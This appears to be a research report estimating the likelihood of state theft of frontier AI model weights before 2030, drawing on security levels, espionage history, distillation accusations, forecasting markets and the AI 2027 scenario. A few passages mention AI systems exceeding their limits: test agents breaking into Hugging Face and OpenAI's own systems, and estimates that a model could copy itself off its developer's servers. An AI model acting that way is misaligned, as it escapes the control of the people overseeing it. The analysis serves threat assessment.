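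The OpenAI recording device case comes close to what RAND means by a recruited insider. In October 2026, according to The Indian Express, federal agents arrested an engineer at the company, a Saudi national, and charged him with planting the device. A court filing says he used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. No court has tried the case, and a royal's business venture isn't necessarily a government operation. But if the charges are true, someone with foreign connections was already working inside a leading developer.

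In response, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, one person told Reuters, and the company says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. But the commercial pressure remains. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security".

SL4 and SL5 would slow research far more than any security measures the companies have announced. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that protecting a developer's research methods from the most capable states would take measures such as isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work. They think some of these might need government help and years of preparation. Weights are easier to protect than ideas, but Ladish still guessed that SL5 could cost a company about a third of its budget.

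The leading developers' weights are therefore probably protected at around SL3 at the end of 2026, and there is no public evidence that any developer has reached SL4. Stopping a standard state operation requires SL4, and stopping a top-priority one requires SL5.

### What spies took from other guarded projects

Nobody has documented a state theft of frontier weights, so forecasters often turn to thefts of other secrets. In all four thefts in the table, the target had good reasons to protect itself.

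| Target | What the spies took | Time before discovery | When it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | The plutonium bomb's design, among much else | About eight years (Klaus Fuchs, 1941–49) | Early 1950 |
| F-35 fighter | Several terabytes of design data | Up to two years, from 2007 | April 2009 |
| NXP, a Dutch chipmaker | Chip designs | More than two years, from late 2017 | Full story in November 2023 |
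| SolarWinds' customers | Emails, documents and security certificates | About 14 months, from 2019 | December 2020 |

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with official clearance, gave the Soviet Union secrets because he believed in its cause. In August 1949 the Soviets tested a bomb that closely copied the American plutonium design, and Fuchs confessed the following January. Theodore Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, had also passed on secrets. American investigators had identified him by about 1950 but couldn't prosecute him without revealing that they had broken Soviet codes, so the public learned his name only in the 1990s. A government can therefore know about a theft for more than forty years without announcing it.

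Ladish puts the cost of the F-35's intellectual property at more than $50 billion. Chinese hackers stole some of it by breaking into the less secure of the many companies that worked on the aircraft and moving on from there. Press reports in 2009 said the intruders hadn't reached the most sensitive material, which was on computers with no internet connection. An AI company can't fully copy that defence because, as RAND points out, a model that customers use online has to run on machines connected to a network.

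NXP might never have noticed its intruders if investigators looking into a break-in at the airline Transavia hadn't traced traffic to NXP's network. Security researchers link the group to China, though that doesn't prove that the Chinese government ordered the theft. NXP said the theft had done it no material damage, and an AI developer might say the same to avoid a public disclosure.

The SolarWinds hackers, whom investigators tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service, tampered with updates to a network-management program. Sella Nevo said in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris that about 18,000 organisations installed the resulting backdoor, and that the hackers chose more than 200 of them to break into, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. They controlled each of those intrusions by hand, which takes a lot of labour and suggests they wanted the information badly.

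Long-term access to a developer's network matters more for stealing weights than it may seem, because a single stolen model falls behind newer ones within months. An intruder who stays for two years can take several generations of models or wait for the one worth having. However, unlike individual stolen documents, part of a weights file isn't useful on its own.

#### Counting only the thefts that came out

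These cases show that states can steal closely guarded secrets. They don't show how often a state that tries will succeed, because the list includes only successful thefts that became public. Suppose spies go after 100 well-protected secrets and steal 30, and that 20 of those thefts eventually become public while the 70 failures never do. A reader would know of 20 attempts, all successful, when the true success rate was 30 per cent. The reader would also think there had been 20 thefts when there had been 30.

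The public record misses many thefts and makes attempts look more successful than they are. Ladish supports the first point with leaked lists of the US National Security Agency's targets, most of which never appeared in any public report of a hack. The evidence for the second point is thinner because few organisations announce that nothing was stolen from them. The Manhattan Project is an exception. The Soviet Union had several sources inside it, but as far as historians know Germany had none, although Germany had at least as much reason to want the bomb. A list of famous thefts leaves out Germany's failure.

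Famous thefts also skew the record because they tend to involve the most important secrets, which states work hardest to steal. People remember Fuchs because the bomb mattered so much. The Manhattan Project would be a fair comparison if a government gave frontier weights the priority that Stalin gave the bomb. If it treated them as one more piece of foreign technology, a closer comparison would be ordinary industrial espionage, where many attempts presumably fail.

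### Why a state might want the weights

States have the strongest motive to steal a model that its developer hasn't released. Banerjee imagines OpenAI using a future model internally to speed up its research fivefold. A country that stole the model could do the same and might overtake its rivals.

How much a country would gain from stealing a model depends on how advanced its own AI already is. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that a stolen model might give an attacker years of advantage. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones. Both can be right, because a state with no serious AI industry would gain years, while China would gain about half a year from stealing a model that had already been released. If the model was unreleased, China would also gain however long the developer had kept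 it to itself.

A state may also want to use a model in ways the developer blocks. Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release because of its hacking ability and gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work, so an intelligence service that wants to use it for attacks can't buy access. Running a stolen copy for a hacking unit would take far fewer chips than running a national chatbot, because the unit would use it much less.

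Free models used to be an easy alternative to theft for such a service, but the best of them are becoming less useful for hacking. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their new models. The companies made these changes after the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The Chinese government can presumably still get what it wants from Chinese companies, but Russia, Iran and North Korea may not be able to, so the changes strengthen their motive to steal weights more than China's. The older models remain available, however, and hackers recently used one of DeepSeek's to attack organisations in 14 countries.

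### Why it might not bother

China's main reason not to steal a model is its limited supply of chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. If Chinese companies struggle to find enough chips for their own models, a stolen model that is six months ahead would compete for the same chips. It could still be worth having, because a better model gets more done with each chip, but it wouldn't remove the shortage.

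Banerjee thinks a government would also suffer diplomatically if the world learned it had stolen a frontier model from the United States. The developers would then tighten their security, so the thief might get only one chance, although he suspects it would get many because security is so hard.

A state that believes it has only one chance to steal weights has another reason to wait for an unreleased model that greatly speeds up research. But if it waits too long, the developer may have reached SL4.

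### Distillation: a cheaper route or a sign of demand?

Chinese companies already get some of what a thief would want by training their models on American models' answers, a practice called distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

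The six reportedly get around American companies' bans on Chinese users by buying access through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations" and by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It dates DeepSeek's collection for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of the models DeepSeek used includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025.

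The developers' own figures are large too. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of conducting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. It later attributed more than nine times as many to Alibaba alone over three months. OpenAI said in September that it had broken up a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot.

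China's government rejects the accusations. It has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses them as a pretext to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Moonshot has denied building its models by distillation. Nobody has published the server logs or training data that would settle the matter, and the accusers are the Chinese companies' commercial rivals and a government that competes with China. But several American developers and three agencies describe the same methods, so large-scale distillation almost certainly happens. It is much less clear how much of the Chinese models' quality comes from it.

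Distillation may make theft unnecessary. It costs little, and the usual penalty is a closed account. A company that can stay within six months of the frontier this way has little reason to ask an intelligence service for help, and the service has less reason to risk a diplomatic crisis.

The opposite reading is that people who go to this much trouble to copy American models would also be willing to steal the weights. The agencies add that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". If the government knows about the copying and doesn't object, it is unlikely to object to stealing weights.

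The second reading is right about demand but overstates the evidence for willingness to steal. Breaking a website's terms of use is much less serious than breaking into its servers, and a company that does the first at no real risk may be unwilling to do the second. Knowing about the campaigns also doesn't mean the government directed them. The advisory gives no indication that the government organised them, and a theft of weights would be state theft only if a government organised it.

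Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards against distillation cut the data that distillers could collect by 90 to 99 per cent. DeepSeek and Moonshot then reportedly turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had looser defences, although IBTimes UK stresses that the claim rests largely on anonymous sources. If the claim is true, it suggests that better protection at one developer needn't increase the demand for theft while another leading developer's model is still easy to distil. If every leading developer made distillation hard, Chinese companies would have to buy records of other people's conversations with the models, do more of their own research, or get the weights.

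Distillation also requires the ability to query a model. It probably lowers the demand for stealing models on sale, but it can't replace theft of the unreleased models that a state would want most. It may even increase demand for those models by showing Chinese developers how much they gain from a better teacher model.

### What this does to the leak-based rate

The biggest adjustment to the leak rate is downward, because both leaks happened after a developer had sent the files to outsiders, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't do that with their best models. The rate for state theft should also be lower because the cost of an operation and the fear of discovery can deter a state, while neither seems to have worried the two leakers much.

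State capability makes theft of model weights more likely, as does the gap between defences at roughly SL3 and attackers at OC4 or OC5. The number of possible attackers also raises the likelihood, since any of several governments could succeed. China gets most of the attention, but some of the others have a stronger motive because they are further behind.

A state's motive to steal could make theft more or less likely overall. It grows with the value of unreleased models and weakens with the shortage of chips and the availability of free models and distillation, and the balance will probably change before 2030. The effect of future security is just as hard to predict, because developers are spending more on it while AI makes attackers faster. Secrecy affects only how many thefts people hear about, not how often states steal weights.

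The chance that a state steals frontier weights by January 2030 is still very uncertain because it depends on how often states try and how likely each attempt is to succeed. If states make one serious attempt every two years and each has a 10 per cent chance of success, the yearly rate is 0.05 and the chance of a theft by that date is 14 per cent. With two attempts a year and the same odds of success, the chance of a theft rises to 46 per cent. If each of those two yearly attempts has a 30 per cent chance of success, it rises to 84 per cent.

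State theft would match the leak rate of 0.3 a year if states made three attempts a year, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. Leading cyber powers could easily make that many attempts, since each can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many target AI companies. The public record doesn't rule out even the highest of these figures. If half of all thefts stay hidden, a true rate of 0.6 a year would still leave about a one-in-three chance of no publicly known theft between March 2023 and December 2026.

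## Forecasting questions and expert polls on weight theft

Nobody outside the intelligence services can count the attempts to steal from AI companies, so every estimate of state theft depends partly on judgement. Users of two forecasting websites have estimated the probability that weights will be leaked or stolen, and security professionals have answered a workshop poll. The websites' estimates range from 1 to 75 per cent, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the questions cover. Most of these estimates come from fewer than 40 people.

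### How the two websites produce a number

On Metaculus, users enter a probability for an event and can change it at any time. The site displays the median forecast, giving recent forecasts more weight. Users don't bet money but earn points for accuracy, under scoring rules designed so that they do best by entering the probability they believe.

Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money called mana (Ṁ). A Yes share pays Ṁ1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of Ṁ0.41 means a 41 per cent chance. Someone who thinks the chance is only 20 per cent can expect to profit by buying No shares, which pushes the Yes price down. Software takes the other side of a trade when no other user does, so even a market that nobody has traded in has a price, normally 50 per cent.

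On both sites, a question resolves Yes or No according to resolution criteria that its author writes in advance. People who want a good score therefore forecast how those criteria will be applied, not whether a theft really happened. Their forecasts can be much lower than the probability of a secret theft, because a question normally resolves No if nobody discovers the theft in time.

### Forecasts on Metaculus

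The oldest of these forecasts is about OPT-175B, a model Meta let researchers apply for before it released LLaMA. In Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), 57 people estimated the chance that a leak or hack would make the weights public before 2023. The median was 1 per cent and the mean 3.4 per cent, so a few people thought a leak was much more likely than the rest did. The question resolved No.

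The 1 per cent is the closing figure, from a time when a leak had few days left in which to happen. Forecasters were probably less confident earlier. Metaculus scores the crowd over the whole life of a question, on a scale where a coin toss earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. A crowd that stayed at 1 per cent throughout would have earned almost 99. This one earned 72.6, which matches a steady forecast of about 17 per cent. (The average may have been lower than that, since any gap before the first forecasts came in would also have reduced the score.)

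LLaMA leaked two months after the question closed. The OPT-175B forecast covered a different model in a different year, so the leak didn't make it wrong. But the forecast would have been a poor guide to whether any restricted model was about to leak.

Metaculus' question *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier…* is broader, covering leaks and thefts by anyone before 1 January 2030. Forecasters entered their own probability and a guess at the crowd's median. As of 28 December 2024, six people had answered. The median of their own forecasts was 57 per cent. The median of their guesses about the crowd was 65 per cent, which is easy to mistake for the forecast.

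According to Metaculus, there were seven forecasters by 11 August 2025, and the median of their own forecasts had risen 11 points to 68 per cent. The guess about the crowd was still 65 per cent. In a group this small, one newcomer and one change of mind could produce an 11-point rise, though it would be striking in a group of several hundred.

The wording also covers more than frontier models. It refers to "any AI system" from a frontier developer, so on a literal reading, the question would resolve Yes if an old speech-recognition program leaked from Google.

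Metaculus' *Will the estimated training FLOPs of any exfiltrated AI exceed the indicated…* addresses that problem by asking how large the stolen model is, measured in FLOPs, the arithmetic operations used to train it. This is a rough measure of a model's cost and capability. The question has five parts, each pairing a year with a threshold, from "10e26" before 2026 to "10e32" before 2040. In standard notation 10e26 means ten times 10^26, but the author may have meant 10^26 itself. A model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would exceed the threshold only under the second reading. "Exfiltrated" could also include an AI that copied itself out. In early 2025 the question had no forecasts.

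The newest question followed the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, when OpenAI's test agents also got into OpenAI's own systems. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…* is about whether those agents took any OpenAI weights. On 9 September, 14 forecasters put the chance of confirmation before 2027 at 7 per cent.

That figure is the chance that the agents took weights and that someone confirms it by the end of the year. A forecaster who enters 7 per cent, and thinks OpenAI would find and admit such a loss only half the time, must believe there is a 14 per cent chance that the agents took weights. Even if the question resolves Yes, this would not be a state theft, because no government directed the agents.

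### Forecasts on Manifold

The busiest Manifold market is *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…*, with 36 traders and a probability of 41 per cent on 9 May 2026. It resolves Yes if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses before 2027 that it suffered a cyberattack and believes the attacker stole the weights of at least one proprietary model. The attack must have happened after the market opened, which was about two and a half years earlier, according to one trader's comment.

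State theft of weights from xAI would not count in this market, because xAI isn't on the list. An employee carrying the files out on a disk would count only if the company called it a cyberattack. A newspaper report or a criminal indictment wouldn't be enough without a disclosure from the company. But the company only has to believe that the weights were stolen, and the model needn't be a frontier one.

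Two automated traders left comments explaining why they thought 41 per cent was too high. One, betting when the price was about 54 per cent, put the chance at roughly 25 per cent. It pointed out that an attacker has to succeed, the stolen material has to include weights and not just code or data, and the company then has to announce the loss, which it has a strong incentive not to do. The other put the chance at 18 per cent. Neither bot gives a track record, so their estimates deserve no special trust, but the argument about disclosure is sound and fits OpenAI's silence about its 2023 breach.

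The second comment accompanied a bet of Ṁ78 on No, which lowered the market's probability from 43.3 to 39.6 per cent. Manifold gives new users Ṁ1,000, so any of them could move this market, the busiest of the group, by almost four percentage points with less than a tenth of their free allowance.

The news that spring may have kept the market's price up. On 23 April 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing…* that an unauthorised third party had gained access to the model, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. According to the second bot's comment, Anthropic said that nobody had stolen the weights, although the headline's "leaked" suggests that they got out. People can use a model on the developer's machines without having a copy of it. Another "Mythos leak", which the first bot mentions, was a blog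 post left in an unsecured data store. Traders who read only headlines might have counted both incidents as near misses, though neither is one under the market's criteria.

None of the four companies had publicly reported a qualifying theft by December 2026, so the market will probably resolve No. That wouldn't show that 41 per cent was a bad estimate, since it implied a 59 per cent chance of No.

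Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a…* has the most careful criteria of all these questions, but it had only three traders on 16 December 2025. Its probability was 50 per cent, where new markets normally start, so it is best not read as a forecast.

The market's description gives a reason Russia might steal a model. Russia can't manufacture its own advanced chips and relies on smuggling or Chinese exports, so it has little chance of training a frontier model. It could instead steal one and use its few chips to run as many copies as possible. Banerjee doubts that Russia could profit from selling access to a stolen model, but the Russian government may want the copies for its own research and spying.

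Another Manifold question is about the year in which a major US AI company will have its frontier weights "leaked and or stolen". Manifold's *When will the weights for Apple's on-device LLM be leaked?* lists it as a related question but shows no price for it. A well-traded market of this kind would help estimate timing, for which the count of past incidents is least useful.

### Converting the forecasts to yearly rates

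The forecasts cover periods of different lengths, so comparing them requires converting them to yearly rates. If p is the chance of at least one event in t years and the rate is constant, the yearly rate is λ = −ln(1 − p)/t. The 65 per cent chance over five years in the December 2024 Metaculus question gives −ln(0.35)/5 ≈ 0.21 events a year. The table uses the forecasters' own probabilities instead of their guesses about the crowd.

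| Event | Date of forecast | People | Chance | Years left | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of any frontier developer's system stolen or leaked before 2030 (Metaculus) | December 2024 | 6 | 57% | 5.0 | 0.17 |
| The same event (Metaculus) | August 2025 | 7 | 68% | 4.4 | 0.26 |
| One of four developers discloses a theft by cyberattack before 2027 (Manifold) | May 2026 | 36 | 41% | 0.65 | 0.81 |
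| Russian actor publicly blamed for a theft before 2030 (Manifold) | December 2025 | 3 | 50% | 4.0 | 0.17 |

The table omits two of the Metaculus forecasts because they cannot be meaningfully converted to yearly rates. The 1 per cent forecast for OPT-175B dates from when the question had almost no time left. The 7 per cent forecast for OpenAI's weights is about whether something happened in July 2026.

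The Metaculus forecasts imply 0.17 to 0.26 leaks or thefts a year, a little below the 0.3 leaks a year that the counted incidents suggest. At the August 2025 forecast rate, the chance of a leak or theft between December 2026 and January 2030 is 55 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for a leak at the rate of the counted incidents. This agreement adds less support than agreement between independent estimates would, because the forecasters may have started from the same two leaks, LLaMA and miqu.

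The four-developer market doesn't fit with the rest. Its event is narrower than the Metaculus one in almost every respect, yet its implied rate is about three times as high. A constant rate of 0.81 a year would imply a 95 per cent chance of such a disclosure between May 2026 and January 2030. By contrast, the August 2025 Metaculus rate gives about a 16 per cent chance of any leak or theft in the last 0.65 years of 2026, so the chance that one of four named companies would announce a theft by cyberattack should have been even lower.

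The market's own history also counts against the high rate. If the rate had been 0.81 a year from the start, the chance of reaching May 2026 without a disclosure would have been only about 13 per cent. The danger could have grown over that time, since AI models certainly became better at hacking. But that should have raised the broader Metaculus forecast too, and there is no forecast from the same month to check whether it did.

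Thin trading probably explains most of the clash. Prices can be unstable when few people trade, as an even smaller market shows. Academics had to apply for the weights of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structure, much as they did for LLaMA's. On 15 December 2024, Manifold's *Will AlphaFold 3 weights be leaked by 2025-01-31?* put the chance of a leak at 75 per cent, with four traders. Its description cited the speed of the LLaMA leak. By 10 January 2025, the chance had fallen to 11 per cent, with six traders.

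Some of that fall would be expected as the deadline approached. At a constant daily risk, a 75 per cent chance with 47 days left becomes 46 per cent with 21 days left. The remaining 35 points of the fall came from the opinions of a handful of people. If the four-developer market was similarly far from a larger group's estimate, its 41 per cent is compatible with a true chance of 15 or 20 per cent.

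Such errors can last because traders gain little by correcting them. A trader who was sure that the four-developer market should have been at 18 per cent could have won some play money by the end of the year. On a question that closes in 2030, the trader would have to tie up play money for years, and the few people who know most about state hacking have better uses for their time.

### The workshop poll of November 2024

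All the forecasts so far either combine state theft with other events or cover only one country. A poll at an AI security workshop on 16 November 2024 addressed state theft more directly. In it, 21 of the 27 respondents agreed that a state actor would "most likely" steal the weights of a frontier model from a US company before 2030.

The 78 per cent figure is the share of respondents who agreed, not the probability of theft. A respondent who thinks the chance is 55 per cent counts the same as one who thinks it is 99 per cent. If all 27 had put the chance at 60 per cent, the poll would have shown 100 per cent agreement.

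If "most likely" means a chance above 50 per cent, and everyone who didn't agree put it at 50 or lower, the votes are consistent with an average estimate anywhere from about 39 to 89 per cent. The average would be about 39 if the 21 who agreed were barely above 50 and the other six thought theft impossible, and about 89 if the 21 were certain of theft and the other six put it at 50.

The median respondent put the chance of state theft by January 2030 above 50 per cent, which implies a rate of at least 0.14 thefts a year over the 5.1 years covered. The same rate gives at least a 34 per cent chance for the period from December 2026. This lower bound falls between the 26 per cent implied by the record if detection is perfect and the 38 per cent implied if half of all thefts stay hidden.

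Dean describes the respondents as security professionals at AI security workshops and says that the polling was anonymous. Their expertise is an advantage over Manifold, where anyone with an account can trade. Some of them may know of attacks that never became public, and anonymity lets them answer without embarrassing an employer. But people who choose to attend these workshops are more likely than their colleagues to think that AI companies' security is inadequate.

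The sample was also small. Even if the workshop had drawn its 27 respondents at random from the whole profession, the result would be consistent with anywhere from about 60 to 90 per cent of security professionals agreeing. Respondents had nothing to gain or lose by being right, and the statement encouraged a quick yes or no instead of a considered probability.

Dean takes the answers as a sign that developers' security is far from adequate against states. Other polls from these workshops support this view. Respondents agreed that companies would probably need government help to reach SL5, and there was some agreement that getting there would take more than six months. They also found it plausible that a spy or a coerced employee would remain among 200 heavily scrutinised staff.

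These answers suggest why so many people expected a theft, but they concern the defenders. The specialists at such a workshop know how networks fail, but they have no obvious advantage in judging whether China's leaders want a model badly enough to risk the consequences or would settle for distillation. Former intelligence officers might think theft more likely, or less likely, than these specialists do.

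The poll also predates several relevant events. Anthropic has since introduced its ASL-3 standard and OpenAI has moved engineers to security work, both of which should lower the estimate. AI agents have also broken into Hugging Face within hours, which should raise it. Two of the five years the poll asked about have now passed without a known state theft, but that gives respondents little reason to change their estimate. At a rate of 0.14 thefts a year, there would be a 75 per cent chance of seeing none in two years, even if every theft came to light.

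### How the wording changes the answer

If a state stole weights and nobody ever found out, the poll statement would be true but the four-developer market would resolve No. A person could therefore agree with the statement and bet against the market without contradicting themselves.

Such differences have a large effect. A forecaster might expect 0.3 leaks and 0.1 state thefts a year between December 2026 and January 2030. She might also expect that half of the state thefts will become public by the deadline, that someone with authority will blame a particular government for half of those, and that the government will be Russia's in a quarter of the cases. Only the first two numbers have any basis in the record, and the rest are illustrative. Without changing any of these beliefs, she would give the following answers.

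| Event by January 2030 | Her answer |
|---|---|
| A leak or a state theft | 71% |
| A leak | 60% |
| A state theft, known or not | 27% |
| A state theft that becomes public in time | 14% |
| A state theft publicly blamed on a particular government | 7% |
| A state theft publicly blamed on Russia | 2% |

A headline writer could describe either the first row or the last as "the chance that someone takes an AI model". An estimate of state theft based on the first row has to exclude leaks, which make up three quarters of the expected events, while one based on the last row has to add hidden thefts and thefts by all other governments.

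Manifold's question about Apple's on-device model is an extreme case. It counts the weights as leaked only if someone posts them online for download, and excludes a researcher who demonstrates a copy. This is a sensible rule for a question about leaks, but it means that a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights and keep them secret without affecting the answer.

The Russian market's detailed criteria avoid much of this vagueness, but writing such criteria requires many decisions. The stolen model must have used more than 10^26 operations in training, and the developer must have annual revenue above $500 million. Unfinished weights count if training was at least 70 per cent complete. No one has published how far training had progressed on the "incomplete models" in the Fireworks AI breach, so it is unclear whether they would meet that rule. None of the known leaks of leading models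 would meet the compute condition. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the required amount.

Under the market's rules, an official finding by a Western government or the victim's own government, including sanctions or an indictment, is enough for attribution. So is a statement by the victim or a report by a major security firm, if a leading news outlet corroborates it. An investigation by journalists alone has to meet a higher standard. The source must name Russian actors, so a reference to "state-sponsored hackers" is not enough. A denial by the victim counts heavily against a Yes, even though the victim has the most reason to deny the theft.

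A Yes resolution would not necessarily mean that a state had stolen weights. "Russian actor" includes Russian nationals and Russia-based groups as well as the intelligence services, provided that authorities describe them as sophisticated. A gang in St Petersburg that stole weights to sell them would qualify. A Russian theft from a Chinese developer would also count if the developer were large enough.

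The deadline is also a problem because the market requires both the theft and the attribution to happen before 2030. A theft that stayed hidden for 21 months, as Linwei Ding's did, would have to begin by the end of March 2028 to count. Thefts in the last 21 months before the deadline, when the models will probably be most valuable, would add almost nothing to the chance of a Yes unless the attacker was careless.

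### What a better question would specify

A question about state theft should specify that the thief is a government or people acting on its instructions. It should exclude leaks, distillation and thefts that a gang carries out for its own profit, which separate questions can cover. Combining them would produce a higher probability, and nobody could tell how much of it came from state theft.

A forecasting question should also define the model by how it ranks at the time of the theft. A fixed threshold such as 10^26 operations covered a few leading models in 2025, but by 2029 it may cover many that hardly anyone would bother to steal. "The developer's best model, or one within six months of it" would stay relevant longer, though someone would still have to judge whether unreleased models qualify. The question should also require that the stolen weights be complete enough to run.

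Separate dates for the theft and the evidence would help most. The question could cover thefts before January 2030 and accept evidence until January 2033, so that a case as slow as Ding's would still count. However, forecasters would wait three more years for their scores and might lose interest. In a companion question, they could estimate the chance that a theft becomes public within two years. The two answers together would show whether a forecaster who gives a low number expects few thefts or expects companies to hide them, which the existing forecasts cannot show.

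Some thefts will never become public, and no rule about evidence can fix that. For those, the best anyone can do is ask informed people for a probability and their reasons, which the workshop could have done instead of holding a vote. Asking for a probability for each year, rather than a single one for the period up to 2030, would also show when they expect the danger to be greatest.

Such a question would need more and better-prepared forecasters than existing questions have attracted. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting site on policy questions, doesn't appear to have asked about weight theft. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts alongside forecasters with strong records, and Good Judgment is a company that sells the forecasts of such people. Both have panels suited to the task. A larger panel would remove the swings that a single bet or a seventh forecaster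 can cause. Its members would still have to guess how often states try, unless some had seen classified reports, and those people might not be free to take part.

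## What AI 2027 assumes, set beside the estimates

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, places the theft of model weights in a specific month, whereas forecasting questions about theft usually set a deadline years away. In the scenario, Chinese spies and hackers steal the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027 on orders from China's leaders. Agent-2 is the best model of OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands for whichever American developer is in the lead at the time.

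### The theft in the story

In AI 2027, Chinese intelligence agencies start planning the theft in mid-2026, when China's leading developer is about six months behind OpenBrain. They think they can get the weights with help from spies inside OpenBrain, but "perhaps only once", because the company would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders have to choose between stealing Agent-1, OpenBrain's current model, and waiting for a better one that they may no longer be able to steal.

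In AI 2027, China waits to steal a better model than Agent-1, as Banerjee suggested a calculating state might. Stealing Agent-1 could have sped up Chinese research by nearly half. Agent-2 triples the pace at which OpenBrain improves its training methods, and OpenBrain keeps it for internal use, so China can't buy access to it.

In AI 2027, an AI system that monitors OpenBrain's network traffic detects an unusual transfer. The company tells the White House, which adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. The president also authorises cyberattacks on the Chinese developer, but they do little immediate damage. By August 2027, China is only two months behind, thanks to Agent-2 and some stolen research secrets. Its research still moves at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks chips.

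Dean, who wrote the security supplement, dates the theft less exactly, to "early 2027", and expects the US government to find out within a month. In both versions, the government learns of the theft quickly and the defences then improve.

### What the security scale implies

Dean split RAND's five security levels into two sets, one for protecting weights (WSL1 to WSL5) and one for protecting research secrets. To reach WSL4, for example, a company has to pass the 95 per cent test (described earlier) against OC4, the standard operations of leading state groups. The table shows his projections for OpenBrain and the size of its weights file at 8 bits per weight.

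| Date | OpenBrain's level | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2.7 | 4 TB |
| December 2026 | 3.3 | 8 TB |
| April 2027 | 3.8 | 10 TB |
| August 2027 | 4.3 | 8 TB |
| December 2027 | 5.0 | 5 TB |

Dean thought the risk from insiders kept companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic at WSL2 in late 2024, since he assumed that about 1,000 employees at the leading company worked with the weights in their daily research. He expected the leader to reach WSL3 during 2026, mostly by restricting the fast internet connections out of its data centres. That projection has held up fairly well, since the leading developers' weights probably have around SL3 protection at the end of 2026.

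A company at WSL3 has not met WSL4, so an OC4 operation has more than a 5 per cent chance of stealing its weights within two months. The company misses WSL4 whether that chance is 6 per cent or 90 per cent. Dean's decimal levels don't narrow the range, because he gives no rule for converting a level of 3.3 into a chance of theft.

If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, six successive operations from December 2026 to December 2027 would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one success, and it would take 14 to make a theft more likely than not. At 30 per cent per attempt, it would take two. The projection of WSL3 is therefore compatible with a theft in February 2027 but doesn't predict one. Predicting one also requires assuming that China gives the order at about that time and that the operation has a good chance of working.

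China could improve its odds with a top-priority (OC5) operation, which only WSL5 is meant to stop. OpenBrain would be nearly two levels short of WSL5, but on this scale, falling short again implies only that the chance of theft is above 5 per cent.

Dean's assumptions about spies make a successful theft more plausible. He supposes that in December 2026 about 2,000 OpenBrain employees have access to the company's most important recent research secrets, and that 20 of them are leaking to China. That is 1 per cent of the staff with access, up from the 0.5 per cent he assumes for 2024, which he considers roughly consistent with the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. Even if his figure of 20 is ten times too high, China would still have two sources. But employees with access to research secrets may not be able to copy the weights, and Dean doesn't estimate how many of the 20 could.

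### No probability for the theft

Dean gives no probability for the Chinese theft, which he "models" as happening, although he does give percentages for other dangers. For example, he puts the chance that OpenBrain's best model could copy itself off the company's servers at 1 per cent in April 2027 and 30 per cent that December.

AI 2027's five authors wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, then threw the result away and did it again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Choosing a likely next step each time produces a believable story, but the whole chain becomes less probable with every step. If a theft in February 2027 depended on five earlier developments, each with a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five happening would be about 17 per cent.

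Eli Lifland, one of the five, made a similar point in AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview for a podcast about AI risk. He recalled that he and his colleagues had thought the particular goals the story gives its AIs were perhaps 10 or 20 per cent likely. "So anything you say individually will be unlikely," he said. AIs could have many different goals, but a state either steals the weights or doesn't, so the theft could be much more likely than 10 or 20 per cent. The month of the theft is more like the goals, because there are many possible months.

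*AI 2027* places artificial general intelligence somewhat earlier than its writers' median forecasts, although 2027 was their single most likely year when they published it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that while they were working on the story, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the "intelligence explosion", when AI begins to speed up its own development dramatically, moved from 2027 to 2028. They kept the story in 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying.

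### The estimates for the same dates

The table applies the earlier estimates to three periods, all beginning on 4 December 2026. The first ends at the end of February 2027, the month in which AI 2027 sets the theft.

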